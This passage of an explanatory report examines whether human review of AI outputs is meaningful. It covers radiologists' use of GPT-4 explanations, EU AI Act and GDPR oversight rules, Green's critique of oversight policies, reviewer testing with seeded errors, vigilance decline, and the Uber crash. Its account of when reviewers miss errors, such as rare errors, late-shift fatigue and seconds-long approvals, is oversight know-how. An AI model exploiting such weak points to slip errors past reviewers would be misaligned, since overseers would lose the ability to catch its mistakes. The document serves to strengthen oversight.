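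Earlier results had been more encouraging, because people working with an LLM had answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from one such study and concluded that participants probably benefited from having some knowledge the model lacked. Someone who gives their own answer when they know it and otherwise copies the model's can do better than either alone, without recognising a mistake in the model's reasoning. That advantage shrinks as models gain more of the knowledge people have. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly, although they may have talked longer because those questions were harder.

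### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Most LLMs can explain their answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested which form of explanation helps doctors diagnose accurately. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan.

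One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw a differential diagnosis (a list of possible conditions) with five conditions ranked by likelihood and a short reason for each. The third saw a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points |
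| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically clear. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's mistakes. However, GPT-4 also diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a diagnosis alone, a difference of five points. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better advice.

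The researchers tried to separate these effects with two analyses. In a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step explanations. But among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, that advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. The excluded cases included many in which the format could have made a difference, so neither analysis settles the question.

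The clearest test of review is how often radiologists adopted a wrong AI diagnosis. They did so about 30% of the time when it came with a flawed step-by-step explanation and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with almost no explanation, so the longer explanation did not obviously help them reject errors. When the AI gave a list of diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and the formats were not all wrong on the same cases, so the list may have been wrong on cases that also misled radiologists.

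Still, the result counts against the common assumption that a list of alternatives keeps a physician's mind open. A plausible list may make it look as if its first entry was chosen after a fair comparison. The lists also averaged 209 words, compared with 63 for the single diagnoses, so the radiologists had more to read and no quicker way to find out which diagnosis was right. The dermatologists who judged an answer by citations that seemed to support it had the same problem.

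### When extra effort is worth it

Designs can make a claim easier to verify by connecting it to something the reviewer can check. A link to the copied invoice rows does this, as does a maze path that changes colour when it crosses a wall. Among approval prompts, Hossain and colleagues' combined statement has the most direct evidence. People got the same facts from it as from the log in less time, but its effect on their decisions remains uncertain. A traffic light also reduces the effort of checking by helping reviewers choose where to look, but only if its ratings are reliable.

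Interrupting alerts and questions about assumptions add effort, but they can direct it usefully. An alert that names the suspicious fare and links to the real one would help more than the alerts Li and colleagues tested, which left people to find the problem. A forced wait gives the reviewer nothing new to check. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest it may still make some people think, but it takes 30 seconds whether or not they do. A general notice adds almost no effort, but only 24% of the people who received Li and colleagues' version noticed it. Long explanations and research guides can do more harm than added effort alone if they leave reviewers more confident in a wrong answer.

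Even a good prompt can be too expensive to show every time. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the prompt with the combined effect took 16.9 seconds longer than the short description and raised the catch rate by 30.8 percentage points. It also made people refuse 5.8 percentage points more of the legitimate requests. The value of that exchange depends on how many requests are unsafe:

| Unsafe requests | Extra reviewing time per additional catch | Extra false rejections per additional catch |
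|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 minutes | 0.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 18 minutes | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 hours | 189 |

These figures assume that people would review requests as carefully when unsafe ones are rare as they did when half were unsafe, which habituation makes unlikely. Fifteen hours might be worth spending to prevent the loss of a company's database, but few users would read the roughly 3,200 detailed prompts required. If automatic checks first remove most of the safe requests, the same prompts can prevent one additional unsafe action for every 18 minutes of a person's time.

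## Testing whether a review is meaningful

After deciding what to ask a reviewer, and when and how to ask it, a designer still has to test whether the reviewer catches errors. European law requires human oversight of some AI decisions but does not specify how well that oversight must work.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring and law enforcement and AI safety components in regulated products. An LLM that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk, while a coding agent that tidies someone's files normally would not.

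The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

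Awareness alone may achieve little. In Qazi and colleagues' study, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even after they had been trained on LLM errors. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out automation bias, since exhaustion and poor motivation also weaken oversight. They add that it requires an understanding of the system's output but never mentions its input. A bank employee might interpret a credit score correctly without noticing that the system had used another customer's records.

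Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for judging when oversight is effective.

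Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Under European guidance, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision, because human involvement must be more than a "token gesture".

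In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a less obvious case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used when deciding whether to offer someone a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) treats this as a case where a person appeared to make the final choice but in practice only monitored the machine.

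The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. An employer can test a review against this definition. If decisions are no better with the reviewer than without, the review is not meaningful in this sense. Passing the test would not prove compliance, because the document is not a legal interpretation.

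### Four conditions for the reviewer

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, introduced in the first section, can help explain why a review fails. The Polish and Australian examples in the table come from the EDPS.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | An action that really changes the outcome | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or forbade advisers from changing an algorithm's classification of job seekers |
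| Access to the facts | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it | A permission prompt shows `python3 setup.py` but not what the script does |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | After dozens of routine prompts, the reviewer no longer takes them in |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce risk while giving other interests their due | Australia's Robodebt scheme set staff targets for the number of welfare debt notices they issued, not for accuracy |

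A reviewer needs all four, so strengthening one may achieve nothing. Training would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager prohibited changes. How much of each the reviewer needs depends on the job. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing university admissions may only need the power to disregard a recommendation.

A measure can also support one condition and damage another. Making reviewers explain each override may encourage them to think carefully, but Sterz and colleagues warn that they may then accept an output they believe is wrong because they cannot justify the override in a report. An employer could reduce this problem by also asking them to explain a random sample of acceptances.

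Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, so the conditions do not set a minimum.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than none if it makes a bad system acceptable. Green examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. The argument goes roughly as follows:

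1. Governments and courts accept algorithms they would not trust alone because a person oversees each decision.
2. That person protects the public only by overriding the algorithm well, understanding it and not relying on it too much.
3. People tend to override algorithms badly. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.
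4. Attempts to improve understanding don't reliably help. In several studies, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and some made people trust wrong predictions more.
5. Over-reliance is very hard to avoid. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. A risk score can also make people give risk more weight than other considerations without realising it.
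6. Oversight therefore usually fails to provide the protection that justified using the algorithm. It still reassures the public and gives officials and vendors someone to blame.

Green's main example of the first step is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that is not allowed to change any is pointless.

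A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates how blame shifts. Police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, and the chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works and obtain public approval. If the algorithm isn't trustworthy enough, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer.

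Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught errors in some studies and better designs can help them catch more. They warn against dismissing oversight before understanding what makes it effective. Green partly agrees, citing an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He says it is an open question how far design and training can improve oversight.

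The newer experiments suggest that the third step often holds. Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists would have scored higher by copying the AI, although they followed its good advice more often than its bad advice. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

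The fourth and fifth steps are weaker if they are taken to mean that nothing works. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were largest, and Qazi and colleagues found that physicians scored higher when they were given a reminder and traffic lights.

Whether a review is meaningful depends largely on whether the reviewer has anything to check the output against. Green mostly discusses predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the answer when making the decision, and Green argues that judging such a prediction is harder than making one. This argument is weaker for outputs that people can compare with a record, such as a legal citation.

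The sixth step also requires that officials would have rejected or improved the algorithm if they could not have pointed to a reviewer, which evidence that reviewers miss errors does not show. Green supports this with cases like *Loomis*, where the court made discretion a condition of using the score, but does not measure how often having a reviewer leads officials to accept an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected or improved.

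### Running the test

Green's demand for evidence is reasonable even for someone who rejects the rest of the argument. An employer could start by saving each output before and after review and asking an independent expert to mark both versions. This compares the same work with and without review, and no customer receives anything unreviewed. Where people used to do the work without AI, their earlier results are worth including too, because readers in Taib and colleagues' study found fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they worked without it.

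The comparison should account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. The reviewer in the first section's table stopped five wrong outputs and nine right ones. That review improves results if the benefit of stopping a wrong output is more than 1.8 times the harm of stopping a right one, before counting the reviewer's time.

Real errors may be too rare to test a review quickly. If the AI gets 2% of its outputs wrong, the expert would have to mark about 5,000 outputs to find 100 errors. Testing with seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real outputs, is much quicker. The dangerous command that Anthropic showed to its paid testers was a seeded error.

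Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the AI's own mistakes, including omissions. An employer who plants only misspelled names will learn only how well reviewers notice misspelled names. If a reviewer accepts a planted error, software must remove it before it reaches anyone else. Reviewers may resent secret tests, so it seems fairer to tell them that errors are planted, but not when or where.

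The test also needs outputs that the expert has confirmed are correct, so that it measures how often reviewers reject correct outputs as well as how often they catch errors. Overall accuracy cannot replace these two rates. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had LLMs judge one another's answers to exam questions. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but GPT-5.5 was right about 80.5% of the time, so accepting every answer unread would have been almost as accurate.

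Choi and colleagues instead measure how much more often a judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. For a human reviewer, this is

discrimination gap = catch rate − false rejection rate.

The gap is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin. The reviewer in the first section's table has a gap of 25% − 5% = 20 percentage points.

The same two rates make it possible to estimate how often the AI is wrong in ordinary work:

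AI error rate = (overall rejection rate − false rejection rate) ÷ discrimination gap.

That reviewer rejected 14 of 200 outputs, or 7%. The estimate is therefore (7% − 5%) ÷ 20% = 10%, which matches the 20 wrong outputs in the table. When the gap is small, a small error in the false rejection rate changes the estimate a lot. If that rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 7% rejection rate would imply that about 14% of outputs were wrong.

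The employer should also record how long each review takes. A 90% catch rate is less useful if reviewers spent ten minutes on each output during the test but can spend only one at work. Half the seeded errors should appear late in the shift, when tired reviewers are likely to miss more. Software should choose the errors' positions at random so that the late results do not come mainly from the fastest reviewers.

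### How many planted errors are enough

Ten seeded errors are too few to show whether a reviewer who catches nine of them is excellent or mediocre. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

| Seeded errors caught | Observed catch rate | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
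| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

A reviewer who misses four in ten errors on average still has about a 5% chance of catching at least nine in a test with ten errors. If an employer tested 20 such reviewers, about one would get a score that looked excellent.

Pooling reviewers' results is faster but can hide a reviewer who isn't checking at all. Suppose ten reviewers each receive ten seeded errors. If nine catch everything and one approves everything unread, the team catches 90 of 100. This average is a poor measure of any one reviewer. The interval in the table would also be too narrow, because it assumes each catch is independent of the others.

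Comparing catch rates at the start and end of a shift takes even more seeded errors. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 errors early and 38 of 50 late, the catch rate falls from 90% to 76%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 28 points to a rise of less than one, so even 100 seeded errors would not quite rule out chance.

An employer may also want to know how many real errors remain after review, which requires checking a sample of accepted outputs. Choi and colleagues warn that concentrating on outputs the AI was unsure about can under-represent confident mistakes. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's exam answers, grouped by how confident the model was. With 200 checked answers, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points if each group's share of the sample matched its share of all answers, and by 4.6 points if every group contributed the same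 number.

Such audits find errors after the fact, and the EDPS points out that harm may already have happened by then and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of a mistake. It recommends more sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Auditors can weight each group's results by its share of all outputs so that the extra sampling doesn't distort the overall estimate.

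### Why frequent seeding flatters the result

Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The EDPS calls the resulting decline in vigilance "well-documented" in research on people who supervise automated systems. In a small study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught fewer errors after an error-free task, which fits this pattern.

Lost attention is one cause. A reviewer may also want stronger evidence before reporting something rare. Signal detection theory can show how much this matters. Suppose the evidence of error follows the two normal curves described in the first section, with their centres two standard deviations apart, and the reviewer wants to make the fewest mistakes in total.

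| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 0.2% |

This imaginary reviewer is equally attentive and able to recognise errors in all three rows. Only how much evidence they need to reject an output changes. They would catch 84% of the errors in a test where half the outputs were wrong, but only 17% at work.

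Real reviewers do not adjust this precisely, and a reviewer who cares more about dangerous errors will reject on weaker evidence. In this model, if one output in 50 were wrong, a reviewer who treated a missed error as 49 times as bad as a false rejection would again catch 84% of the errors, but would also reject 16% of the correct outputs.

To limit the distortion, an employer can spread the seeded errors over a longer period. If a reviewer sees 200 outputs a day and four are wrong, adding 20 seeded errors a day would provide 100 in a working week, but would raise the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 11%. Adding two a day would raise the share only to 3%, but it would take ten weeks to reach 100.

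Frequent seeding can still be useful as training. The EDPS recommends learning from Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into airport X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners immediately find out whether they spotted each one. If this keeps them alert, they may also catch more real weapons, and the measured catch rate is a fair guide while the insertions continue. An employer who seeds errors for a month and then stops should expect reviewers to catch fewer errors afterwards.

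### Signs of a review in name only

Few employers will have run such a test, so an auditor often has to start with ordinary records. Each sign of an inadequate review in those records also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost always agree with the AI | They may approve without reading | The AI may almost always be right |
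| Reviews take a few seconds | There may be no time to check anything | The output may be short, or the reviewer may already know the case |
| Reviewers never open the supporting documents | They may be relying on how the answer looks | The screen may already show the facts they need |
| Managers set targets for the number of reviews | Speed may matter more than accuracy | The targets may leave enough time for a proper check |
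| Reviewers often overrule the AI | They may be doing it to seem useful | The AI may be poor and the reviewers good |

Spain's VioGén system assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, nobody can interpret this figure without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong.

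Green notes that some official guidance treats reviewers agreeing with the system very often as a sign that decisions are really automated. A reviewer could satisfy it by overruling a few sound recommendations each week. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may deliberately override outputs to feel needed.

Several signs together are more convincing than one. An 800-word draft takes more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace. If a reviewer approves such drafts in five seconds and never opens a source, a high agreement rate is unlikely to come from careful checking. Seeded errors can then settle the question by showing whether the reviewer stops an output known to be wrong.

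Whoever investigates a review should have no stake in a good result. The EDPS recommends regular external audits and discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into the system. The proposal would require organisations to justify using the AI, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions and publish test results.

### When the reviewer had no real chance

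In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while an employee sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the official investigation. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but failed to recognise a person crossing the road. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly watching a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

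Nobody could have prevented the collision by responding to that warning. But the driver's job was to watch the road, and a driver who was watching might have noticed the pedestrian earlier. Looking away was a failing, but a predictable one, because the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the driver. According to Chiodo and colleagues, criminal and civil liability fell on the driver and none on Uber, despite the late warning and the company's poor safety culture.

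The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame and so protects the company and its technology, just as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions suggest a fairer way to divide responsibility. They argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the power to reduce it, know enough, and control their own actions. More than one party can meet these conditions. The driver could have looked up, and Uber could have designed an earlier warning and a job that did not depend on constant attention to an uneventful road.

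Chiodo and colleagues favour having a person and an AI work together over many exchanges, because this gives the person more influence and reveals more of how the system reached its result. But they acknowledge that it also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a harm, and so to divide responsibility. They suggest that courts look to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the court divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. AI cases have no comparable measure, because a confusing screen and an excessive workload can't be measured in the same unit.

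Some reviewers should still be held responsible, because people who expect no consequences have less reason to check. Chiodo and colleagues would not excuse malice or serious negligence. The lawyer who skips a quick look-up and files a false citation also had a real chance to catch the error.

Seeded errors can help distinguish these cases after something has gone wrong. If most reviewers catch 85% of similar errors under the same workload and one catches 20%, it makes sense to look at what that person did. If they all catch about 15%, almost anyone in the job would probably have missed the error. An employer who knew this and still presented the review as a safeguard would be more responsible than the reviewer who approved the output.
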